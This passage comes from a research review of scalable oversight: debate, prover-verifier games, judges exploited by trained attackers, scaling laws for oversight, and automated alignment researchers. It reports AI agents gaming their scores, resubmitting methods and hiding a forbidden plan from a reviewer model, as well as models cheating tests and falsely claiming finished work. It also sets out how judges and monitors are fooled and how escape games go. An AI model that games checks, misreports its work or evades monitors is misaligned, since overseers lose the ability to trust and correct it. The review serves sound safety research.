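2. They then hold the verifier fixed and train the prover in both roles against it.

Old exploits stay in the verifier's training data, which should stop them from working again. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to make its wrong solutions as convincing as correct ones. Since the helpful and sneaky provers shared one model, the delay might have had nothing to do with the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers, using three reward rules. The outcome depended on the verifier's size, measured by the computation used in its initial training.

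| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result over the rounds |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and produced weak provers |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fifth round |
| 1/100 | After the first round, no attack worked within 8,000 steps |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust |

The researchers could not rule out poor training settings at the two extremes. But they suspected that a very small verifier cannot check the work at all, while a prover much like its verifier can easily predict the verifier's mistakes. If so, a stronger judge is not always easier to patch.

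The successful attacks also became harder for anyone to spot as the verifier stopped accepting nonsense. One early solution that fooled the verifier answered a question about a lemonade sale by speculating about the seller's motives. A later one calculated in orderly steps how much paint was needed to cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon, but gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the number of gallons to buy from three to four, and each flatmate's share of the cost from $75 to $100.

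A different reward rule put giving the answer each role required, correct for the helpful prover and incorrect for the sneaky one, ahead of being convincing. The two provers quickly settled into different styles, and the researchers think retraining then taught the verifier to recognise those styles instead of checking the mathematics. The number of steps needed to fool it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Under the more successful rule, a tiny classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last, so the verifier could no longer rely on style.

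Contractors with 45 seconds per solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. But the prover was right about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They avoid most of this loss by training one model to solve the problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution, without changing the answer, in a form the verifier can check. In their smaller experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the translator's versions 56.9%, and a prover trained with the earlier method 22.3%.

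The sneaky translator also took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. However, Kim and Lee reported only two rounds and did not test whether people found the solutions easier to check. They used the known answers to train both the solver and the verifier, and also gave those answers to the sneaky translator so that it would not be right by accident.

### Paying a model to exploit its judge

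An oversight method that works in one experiment may have worked only because the model never came across the judge's weak spot. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to test for this. The researchers gave a model extra reward whenever a flawed judge rated its work higher than a flawless judge would. They did not retrain the judge, so the study covers finding weaknesses but not fixing them.

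The task was a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The model is given six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then picks words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words it picks. The judge estimates this score by comparing words, and the researchers gave it flaws. A negligent judge ignores two of the bad words, while a biased judge halves the similarity between the clue and two of the bad words.

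The judge also got two kinds of help. In consultancy, the model lists the good words it expects the program to pick. With critiques, a second model also names bad words that it claims the program would pick first, and the judge only has to check those claims.

| Help for the judge | Judge's flaw | True score, ordinary training | True score, exploitation rewarded | Correct verdicts, exploitation rewarded |
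|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 25% |
| None | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 22% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 67% |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 65% |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 65% |

With a flawless judge and no help, the model scored 3.29. In the first row, rewarding exploitation cut the true score by more than a third, but the judge's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so anyone who saw just the estimate would hardly have noticed the drop.

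Critiques made up for the judge's negligence because the critic did the searching the judge had skipped. The rules of the game guaranteed this result, so it is weak evidence about real judges. A commenter also pointed out that a critique in this game can never be too persuasive, because the strongest objection is always the bad word that limits the score. The baseless attacks Wells and colleagues saw were therefore unlikely to arise, except perhaps with a biased judge.

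Neither kind of help corrects the judge's bias, because the judge still makes the final comparison. A panel would not help if every judge shared the bias. The protocol would then have to make the model correct the bias for them, which the researchers consider difficult.

Passing such a test also depends on how strong the attacker is. A simple best-of-N search that chose clues and arguments to please the judge did more damage than the trained model. In consultancy with a negligent judge, the true score fell to 1.09 under the search, compared with 2.35 under the trained model. The researchers suspect that the search exploited random quirks in how the program measures similarity. Their training runs also had not fully converged, so longer runs might have found more weaknesses.

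### When nobody has the true labels

In all three lines of work, the researchers could check when the judge was wrong. Kirchner's team had an answer key, Wolf's team had a gold model whose preferences were defined as the truth, and the Codenames researchers had a flawless judge. Without such a source of ground truth, nobody could identify which outputs to retrain the judge on or calculate the sneaky prover's reward.

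Researchers now build tasks to supply the missing labels. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its solution, and a separate check shows which it did. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, provides reasoning with the errors already marked. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that the field still lacked reliable ways to measure reward hacking at scale. Such tasks help researchers develop a patch, but they do not show whether it works on questions whose answers nobody can check.

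Kirchner and colleagues hope that if a prover is trained on many subjects with known answers, its solutions will stay easy to check in other subjects. They trained on a single set of problems and did not test this. Such a test is probably the most important missing experiment for these games, because developers could reward correctness directly where every answer is known.

They also suggest using consistency as a signal. If a judge accepts two different final answers to the same problem, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, which can be detected without an answer key. But the contradiction does not show which verdict to correct, and this check misses a model that always gives the same wrong answer.

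The labels then have to come from people. Gao and colleagues note that their scaling law does not cover a second kind of over-optimisation, which comes from the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. Retraining cannot close that gap because it only makes the judge's choices match the labellers' more closely.

The gap may also widen as the cycle continues. In a pilot study by Kirchner's team, contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from one round to the next. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. But if they had been labelling the verifier's training data, each round of patching would have led to subtler errors and less accurate labels in the next round.

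## Whether oversight and repair speed up as models improve

Most teams have tested their patches on models of a single generation, while developers keep releasing stronger ones. A patch that takes a year to find and test therefore has to work on a system that did not exist when the work began. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets, and argues that automating AI research could widen or narrow it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers report already getting far less time to study a model before its release. But stronger models are also better judges, and they could look for patches themselves.

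### A contest between rated players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a usually stronger system that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. If the overseer's rating is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

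An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%. At 800 points lower it wins about 1%.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game, which need not rise in step with general ability. Engels and colleagues describe the relationship as a line in three parts. The rating is flat while a model's general ability is too low for it to play the game at all, then climbs steadily, and flattens again once the model plays about as well as the game allows. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this shape. A single scale of ability may be too simple for debate, though, since Elasky and colleagues found that a judge's ability to solve the problems did not predict whether a critic helped it.

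The researchers then fitted such lines for four oversight games. They measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. One game was debate, in which the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. The others were Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden killer, a code review in which one model hides a backdoor in a program, and a role-played attempt by an AI system to escape its developer.

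The debate results were encouraging, because more capable judges did better while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' performance to stay flat as capability rose, since the two debaters oppose each other. On one of the four sets of questions, though, more capable judges did hardly any better either. In the code review, attackers gained more from general ability than reviewers did, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

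The slopes of these lines determine how long a patch lasts. Suppose a patch adds 100 points to the overseer's rating, and each further point of general ability adds one point to the overseer's rating and two to its opponent's. Once both have gained 100 points of general ability, the patch's benefit is gone. With the slopes reversed, the overseer would keep pulling ahead without any new patch. A test on one pair of models cannot distinguish these cases because it measures the overseer's lead at one moment, not how the lead changes.

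### When each generation supervises the next

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, so no model has to oversee a much stronger one directly. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step.

The table applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a 400-point gap in general ability, assuming that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating.

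| Overseer's lead in the game when both sides have equal general ability | One step of 400 | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |

If the game gives the overseer no advantage, splitting the gap makes things worse, because the overseer is the weaker side at every step and has to win each time. Splitting helps only when the rules already favour the overseer, and too many steps reduce the benefit. It helps much more when the gap is larger. If the rules give the overseer a lead of 400 and the gap is 1,200, replacing a single step with six steps of 200 raises the chance of success from about 1% to only about 19%.

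Using their fitted lines and the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates for a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden backdoors | 10.0% |
| Role-played escape | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall as the gap widens. Debate's much higher rate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge guessing at random would be right in half of all debates, while a player making random moves would almost never win the other games. This is also why the estimate for debate levels off at about 50%. A 400-point gap is wider than any the researchers tested. Their 14 models had Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so the figures depend on the linear trends continuing beyond the data.

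Repetition adds to the risk. If a single failure would mean permanent loss of control, and each round of nested oversight fails with probability p, the number of rounds until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If each round has an independent 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after between six and seven rounds. With a 1% chance per round, that takes 69 rounds. Faster development fits more rounds into each year, so the failure rate per round has to fall to keep the yearly risk constant.

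### What the model of nested oversight leaves out

The calculation assumes the game's rules stay the same from one generation to the next. In practice, developers would patch the protocol between generations, which could raise the overseer's line or make it steeper. They could also discover a flaw that the line did not predict. For instance, debaters might be able to use obfuscated arguments only once they can build long enough arguments, and the judge's success rate could then drop suddenly.

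The players were also finished models that were prompted, not trained, to win, so the lines show how oversight changes with ability under very little optimisation pressure. Wells and colleagues saw the judge's verdicts get worse within a single training run, while the debaters' underlying model stayed the same size. That could still happen even if the line for prompted debaters is flat. Another gap, which Engels and colleagues mention, is that capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

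Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent. If every generation shares one blind spot, a system that exploits it could get past all of them. Shared strengths would have the opposite effect. Two steps that each succeed 76% of the time will both succeed 58% of the time if independent, but 76% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. The researchers tested only single steps, so they could not tell which effect is larger.

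### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Nested oversight uses stronger models as overseers, and these models could also do the repair work. Anthropic tested this twice in 2026. In one test, published in April as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of its model Claude worked on an oversight problem in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one which of two chat responses is better. They did much better than human researchers. But the improvement disappeared when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production models, according to the news site The Decoder.

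The August study by Chen and colleagues was broader, covering ten known failures, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

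The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore closes 75% of the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. Requiring improvement on several benchmarks mattered because methods developed on only one did not carry over to others.

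Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

The 28 human researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

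However, the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not regard this as a direct comparison. Anthropic highlights that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal, which favors the agents. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. There is strong evidence that agents can search quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that their ideas are better than people's.

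The patches may also have reduced the models' general abilities. The researchers rejected any method that clearly did so, but their tests could miss a drop of about ten points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version on Anthropic's blog, that scores for following instructions fell after patching for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, but they probably weren't all due to chance, since scores fell in all ten cases.

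In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. This resembles one step of nested oversight, but a very small one, because the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the audit that produced the scores, so its result looks better against the released model than it should.

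### Researchers that try to beat the score

Automated researchers can exploit the metric used to score them, just as debaters can exploit a judge. In one study, a monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. None of the methods the study reports came from these attempts.

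Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning. This may not last. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that let the UK's AI Security Institute monitor recent models are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Why the claim covers only failures with benchmarks

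Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can already measure, because the agents need a score to improve against. Some failures are too new to have a benchmark. Others were too rare or harmless in weaker models for anyone to build one, but could be dangerous in a stronger model.

Speed also depends on how long each test in the benchmark takes. With five agents working in parallel, 150 half-hour training runs take 15 hours. If a failure appeared only after an AI agent had worked on a task for two days, 150 tests would take the same five agents 60 days. Chen and colleagues worry that this may make alignment improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers run only the most promising.

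This limit applies to some patches to debate but not others. On mathematics problems with known answers, an automated researcher could vary the word limit, the order of speeches or the critic's reward and measure how each change affects verdicts and solutions. This could reduce years of trial and error to weeks. But the search requires correct labels, and so does retraining a judge.

### Errors that reviewers do not see

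Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could lead developers to trust a dangerous system even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

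If training rewards research that reviewers approve of, the errors that remain will be the ones reviewers tend to miss. This is judge hacking with the reviewer as judge, and it can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see from the name what the test is about.

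Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance rises to one in ten. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share assumptions, and nobody may know which ones.

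Scientists usually correct such errors through repeated testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on this process, because the experiment that exposes an overconfident safety assessment may be the release of a misaligned system. This objection applies fully to the decision that a patched protocol is ready for a system whose work nobody can check, but less to the patching cycles of 2019 to 2026, when researchers could make mistakes without serious harm.

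They argue their case but do not measure it, and they do not estimate how often serious errors would get through. The evidence they cite from current models involves errors that people did catch. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing. Chen and colleagues cite the same argument as a reason to work on failures with benchmarks, so the two papers are compatible.

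Training agents to do this kind of research well itself depends on scalable oversight, because developers must reward good judgement on questions that people judge badly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols are ready for this. Splitting a question into parts leaves some parts that experts still disagree about, and the protocols have no satisfactory way to recombine parts whose errors are related. An automated researcher trained with these protocols could therefore be least reliable when judging patches for their weaknesses.

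Bowkis and colleagues propose tests that would partly avoid the circularity. Non-experts could use a protocol to supervise work that experts can check, or agents could attempt research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended. In another test, one team would have an agent hide errors in research papers, and a second team would search for them with AI help. All of these tests need someone who knows the right answer, so they cannot cover alignment arguments that no person can follow.

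## Which flaws were fixed, which were not, and why

The table sets the main find-and-fix cycles side by side.

| Flaw | How researchers found it | Patch | What it cost | What appeared next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters evade questions (2019) | People debated physics puzzles | Structured rounds of short claims | Less context for the judge | True claims that mislead together, and more trouble with ambiguity |
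| Debaters shift the meaning of a word (2019) | The same debates | Cross-examination of a saved copy | Hard to arrange with people, and may make training unstable | Obfuscated arguments |
| Obfuscated arguments (2020) | The same debates, then hand-built examples | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Rejects true answers that have no stable argument | An error in the proof, since corrected, and players that did not learn |
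| Wrong solutions fool a small verifier (2024) | A model trained to fool it | Retraining on solutions from all earlier rounds | An answer key, and a less accurate prover | Subtler errors that people found harder to spot |
| A language model over-optimises against a reward model (2025) | A "gold" model scored the outputs | Four rounds of retraining | 1,000 new comparisons a round, and sometimes a restart of the language model | Milder over-optimisation, with gains levelling off |
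| Selected programs please the judge but fail (2026) | Best-of-N selection with known answers | A critique, then a rebuttal | Many more model calls | Worse Lean proofs after the rebuttal |
| The proposer hacks the judge (2026) | Verdicts compared with known answers | A critic trained alongside the proposer | Slower training | A critic that won through length |
| The critic wins through length (2026) | Preliminary training runs | A limit of 50 to 150 words | Less room to explain subtle errors | Quibbles and emphatic language, and bluffing before a weaker judge |
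| The critic attacks correct solutions (2026) | Verdicts got worse, and transcripts showed why | Proposed: a penalty for baseless critiques, or simultaneous final statements | Not known | No results yet |
| The players learn almost nothing (2026) | Training curves stayed flat | Proposed: training in stages | Not known | No results yet |

Another problem followed every patch researchers tried, though it was sometimes milder. How well a patch worked depended largely on the kind of flaw. Some flaws were loopholes in the rules, and others were biases of the judge. Obfuscated arguments came from limits on what the debaters can compute, and some players learned nothing because their training failed.

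### Loopholes in the rules

Researchers had the most success fixing loopholes, which are moves that the rules permit and that help a player win without a better argument. Examples include shifting the meaning of a word and saving an objection for a final turn that the proposer cannot answer. Researchers could work out from the rules who gains from such a move, and a new rule could then remove the gain for every player, however skilled. Cross-examination is one such rule, although the evidence for it is mostly reasoning.

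A patch is also safer if a program can enforce it instead of a judge. A program can save a copy, count words or set the order of speeches, and the players' arguments can't change what it does. But a judge has to decide whether a critique was baseless or whether a closing speech raised a new point, and the players can try to influence that decision too. The proposed penalty for baseless critiques is therefore riskier than simultaneous final statements, although it deals more directly with the critic's incentive to attack everything.

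### Biases of the judge

A biased judge responds to something other than correctness, such as length or a confident tone. Researchers have limited what the players may send the judge, added an opponent who can reply, and retrained the judge. These patches reduced the damage from the bias but did not remove it.

Slowing a judge's decline may be enough if training ends before the decline does serious harm. Kenton and colleagues found that a weakened judge with a rebuttal started out less reliable than a normal judge without a rebuttal, but got worse at a similar rate. Since the proposer ended up almost as accurate with the weakened judge, they suggest that the speed of the decline may matter more than the starting level. In a longer run, even a slow decline could eventually do harm. They also have no detailed explanation of why debate keeps verdicts stable, so it is hard to predict when debate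 will stop working.

Some flaws combine a loophole in the rules with a bias in the judge. Attacking correct solutions worked because harsh language swayed the judge and the rules rewarded only rejections. The same rule did less harm at Google DeepMind, so a loophole may matter little if the judge can resist the tactics that the loophole allows. Closing the loophole is still worthwhile when nobody knows how to correct the bias.

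### Limits on what the debaters can compute

A debater may use an obfuscated argument without breaking any rule, and the judge may be unbiased. Nobody knows where the error is, and a new rule cannot reveal it. Adding computing power brings only slow progress, because a critic that checks claims at random may need twice as much for each extra level of the argument.

Barnes and Christiano suggested that researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from data without debating each case. Prover-estimator debate takes the first approach, but it rejects some true answers. Li and colleagues later proved a limit on protocols that treat human judgement as a black box. Under that limit, a patch can change which true answers such a protocol loses, but it cannot recover all of them.

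### Failures of training

A protocol that rewards honesty can still fail if training does not find the honest strategy. Guan and Hou attribute their failed runs to four theoretical assumptions that did not hold: accurate estimates, stable splits, players that adapt to each other, and reliable rulings.

Ordinary engineering may fix such failures. Google DeepMind kept two-player training stable by making the model learn more slowly. Guan and Hou suggest limiting subclaims to a few fixed forms, such as quoting evidence or pointing out a contradiction, and starting with claims that a program can check. Kenton and colleagues suspect that having one model play both roles may interfere with its learning, but using two models would double the memory needed.

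Failed training can also hide other flaws, because players that learn nothing discover no loopholes. A failed run therefore gives little evidence about whether the rules are sound. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to attack correct solutions because its training worked. Researchers should expect to find more loopholes and biases as the engineering improves.

### A simple model of convergence

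Software engineers have long asked a similar question about bugs. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derived an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate after a period of testing and repair. For an oversight protocol, a test would be a debate whose verdict somebody checks, and a failure would be a wrong verdict.

Suppose a flaw causes a failure in a random debate at rate λ, and researchers fix it the first time it does. The chance that it survives t tests is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the later failure rate is

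λe^(−λt)

The table shows what this means after 10,000 tests.

| How often the flaw causes a failure | Chance that it survives | Expected failures per million later debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

Testing almost certainly finds the common flaws, and the rarest ones do little harm even if they survive. The worst case is a flaw with λ = 1/t, which contributes 1/(e·t). N flaws together therefore contribute at most N/(e·t). With 100 flaws and 10,000 tests, the bound is

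100 / (2.718 × 10,000) ≈ 0.37%

To use the bound, researchers need to estimate how many flaws there are, but not how common each one is. Doubling the number of tests halves the bound. The bound usually overstates the failure rate, because the two are equal only if every flaw has the same, worst possible rate. If the flaws' rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, the true failure rate could be about four times lower than the bound.

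Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with failure records from experimental programs and industrial systems and found broad agreement. In one telephone-exchange system, failures became more frequent again after long use, apparently because new exchanges used the software in new ways. A protocol's failures could also become more frequent again when developers apply it to a new generation of debaters.

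### What optimisation does to the bound

A failure rate of 0.37% might be tolerable if the debaters never changed. But suppose a system tries 1,000 variants of an argument and keeps what works. If each variant independently has a 0.37% chance of exploiting a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00368)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%

This example is illustrative and doesn't use measurements from a real protocol. The similarity between variants of one argument would lower the chance of success, while training would raise it by building on partial successes.

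Researchers would need about 3.7 million tests instead of 10,000 to bring the 97% down to 1%. The number of tests has to grow roughly in proportion to the size of the search, and 1,000 variants is a small search. A hundred training steps in Wells and colleagues' set-up contain 51,200 debates. At a rate of 0.37%, flaws would decide about 190 of them even if training never made any flaw more common.

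Researchers can search for flaws in the same way, by training a model, like the sneaky prover, to exploit the judge. Such a model can find weaknesses much faster than random tests. Each exploit it finds helps the researchers as long as somebody recognises it as a failure of the judge.

### The assumptions behind convergence

In this model, repeated patching converges only if the number of flaws is finite, someone recognises each failure, and patches introduce no new flaws and keep working under more pressure.

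Bishop and Bloomfield point out that if a program had infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and repair would never lower its failure rate. Obfuscated arguments come close to this. A dishonest debater can always build another one with its error somewhere else, and finding one error does not help anyone find the next. The long critiques at Google DeepMind were easier to deal with because, although the critic could write any number of them, they all worked through a single bias, and a single word limit contained them. The number of flaws thus depends partly on how researchers patch. A team that bans misleading phrases one at a time has far more flaws to fix than a team that finds out why the phrases mislead.

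The model also assumes that testers notice and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a flaw has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, the bound rises to

N·d / (e·t)

With d = 10, the bound rises from 0.37% to 3.7%. If nobody ever recognises the failures, there is no useful bound. Wu's method in *RLAC* comes close to meeting this assumption because an external validator checks the errors that the critic alleges. The assumption would not hold in prover-verifier games if people had to replace the answer key. If they missed more errors each round, as contractors did in the pilot study by Kirchner's team, d would keep rising and could cancel out the benefit of further testing.

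A patch that adds a flaw does not necessarily prevent convergence. In Bishop and Bloomfield's model, the new flaw has simply gone through fewer tests. If a patch introduces it after 9,000 of 10,000 tests, it can contribute up to ten times as much to the failure rate as an original flaw, but the difference fades with more testing. The average number of new flaws per patch, r, matters more. If r is below one, N original flaws lead to an expected total of

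N / (1 − r)

If r is the share of patches that add a new flaw, a protocol that starts with 100 flaws will need 200 repairs in total when r is 0.5, and 1,000 when r is 0.9. If every patch adds a flaw, the repairs never end. This calculation assumes that patches don't worsen existing flaws, but the structured rounds of 2019 made ambiguity a bigger problem. Published cases are a poor guide to r because researchers stop looking for flaws at different points.

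The last assumption is the hardest to meet. The bound treats λ as fixed, but training makes successful exploits more common. Bishop and Bloomfield do consider programs whose use changes over time. Failures may become more frequent whenever a new kind of use begins, but the bound holds again once testing has covered every kind. Testing of an oversight protocol never reaches that point as long as developers keep building stronger debaters.

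The word limit worked throughout a training run with one judge, but a critic under the same kind of limit successfully bluffed a weaker judge. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers of the same model class as the helpful one, so a good result does not establish soundness against a stronger successor. The closest thing to a patch that meets this assumption is Li and colleagues' critic, which chooses at random, but its guarantee holds only while the judge rules correctly on the final claims.

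### Why the studies are hard to compare

One training run can look like a success on one measure and a failure on another. In the runs by Wells and colleagues, the proposer's solutions improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. The studies also used different measures, so their results can't be directly converted into one another. Arnesen and colleagues measured judge accuracy, Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, and Kenton and colleagues used both the proposer's accuracy and the correlation between verdicts and the truth. Kirchner and colleagues counted how many training steps an attacker needed to fool the verifier.

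Arcadia Alignment argues for measuring proposer accuracy because debate training aims to produce a better model, not necessarily a better judge. This makes sense if developers will use the proposer on its own. But proposer accuracy does not measure what the critic has learned, and it can reveal problems late. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the judge's correlation with the truth fell steadily, while the proposer's accuracy rose at first and then fell.

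Even a simple measure can be misleading. In Guan and Hou's runs without training, the estimator sometimes appeared to have a perfect error score of zero because it had failed to output a valid probability to score.

### The scalable oversight benchmark

In April 2025 Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a benchmark for comparing different protocols on one scale. To show the problem with judge accuracy as a measure, they imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time, so under OpenTrust the judge would be right just as often without any oversight.

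OpenTrust scores zero on the proposed alternative measure, the score difference, because lying works as well as telling the truth. Researchers can also use the score difference to compare a protocol with a judge who hears no arguments, even when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. The unaided judge's score measures how much a system would gain by arguing for the truth if its reward depended only on what the judge already believed.

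The researchers released software that calculates the score difference for any protocol, given an AI system, a judge and questions with known answers. In their demonstration, some of the AI systems had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not. They used squared errors instead of logarithms to avoid infinite scores. With p(true) and p(false) again standing for the judge's belief in each answer after the system has argued for it, their formula simplifies to

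score difference = 2 × (p(true) − p(false))

The highest possible score is therefore 2.

| Protocol | Average score difference | Gap between the judge's two beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

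The single argument, which stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, did no better than the judge's own opinion. Consultancy differs mainly in that the judge can ask questions, which seems to have given the consultant more chances to mislead. In debate, neither the number of turns nor whether the debaters spoke simultaneously made a significant difference. The problems may have been too easy for extra turns to matter.

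The benchmark also relates the score difference to each system's overall persuasiveness, as an indication of what would happen with stronger systems. In all four versions of debate, more persuasive systems had more to gain from honesty. In consultancy, this trend held in two versions and reversed in the other two. These trends rest on 100 questions, one judge and five AI set-ups. The systems argued for false answers only because a prompt told them to, and a system trained to deceive might do it better.

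Later studies have not settled on this scale. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study with human participants, notes the objection to assigning the consultant an answer and lets the consultant choose one instead. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues had warned that results from that version depend heavily on how truthful current models are. The 2026 training studies at Google DeepMind and by Wells and colleagues used other measures.

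An average score can also hide the cases that training would exploit. If the score difference is 1.4 on 99 questions and −1.4 on the hundredth, the average is still 1.37, even though lying scores higher than telling the truth on the last question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at a protocol's worst scores too, but left that for later work.

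## Where researchers disagree about patching

Researchers who accept the same measurements can still disagree about whether to keep patching. Some want more experiments, some want a written argument that lists every assumption, and some expect patches to fail against any sufficiently capable system. These groups overlap. For example, Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal and worked on the OpenAI trials, and he is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 on the view that experiments at AI companies will not give enough confidence before someone trains a superintelligence.

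### Improving protocols by experiment

In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael gives a long report on public policy or scientific experiments as an example of work that people need AI help to judge. Experimenters think researchers should find out which kind of help works by trying it with real models and judges. Wells and colleagues learned from transcripts, not from the rules, that a critic would praise a solution and then condemn it in its last speech.

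Experimenters also want to screen patches with tests that use less compute before running full training, which is why Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-N selection. Suppose a team has 20 candidate patches, two of which would survive a full training run. If an initial test passes 80% of the good patches and 30% of the bad ones, about seven go on to training. The team avoids 13 training runs, but each good patch has a one-in-five chance of being discarded. The benefit depends on how well the initial test predicts the results of training, and best-of-N predicts them poorly for rare tricks.

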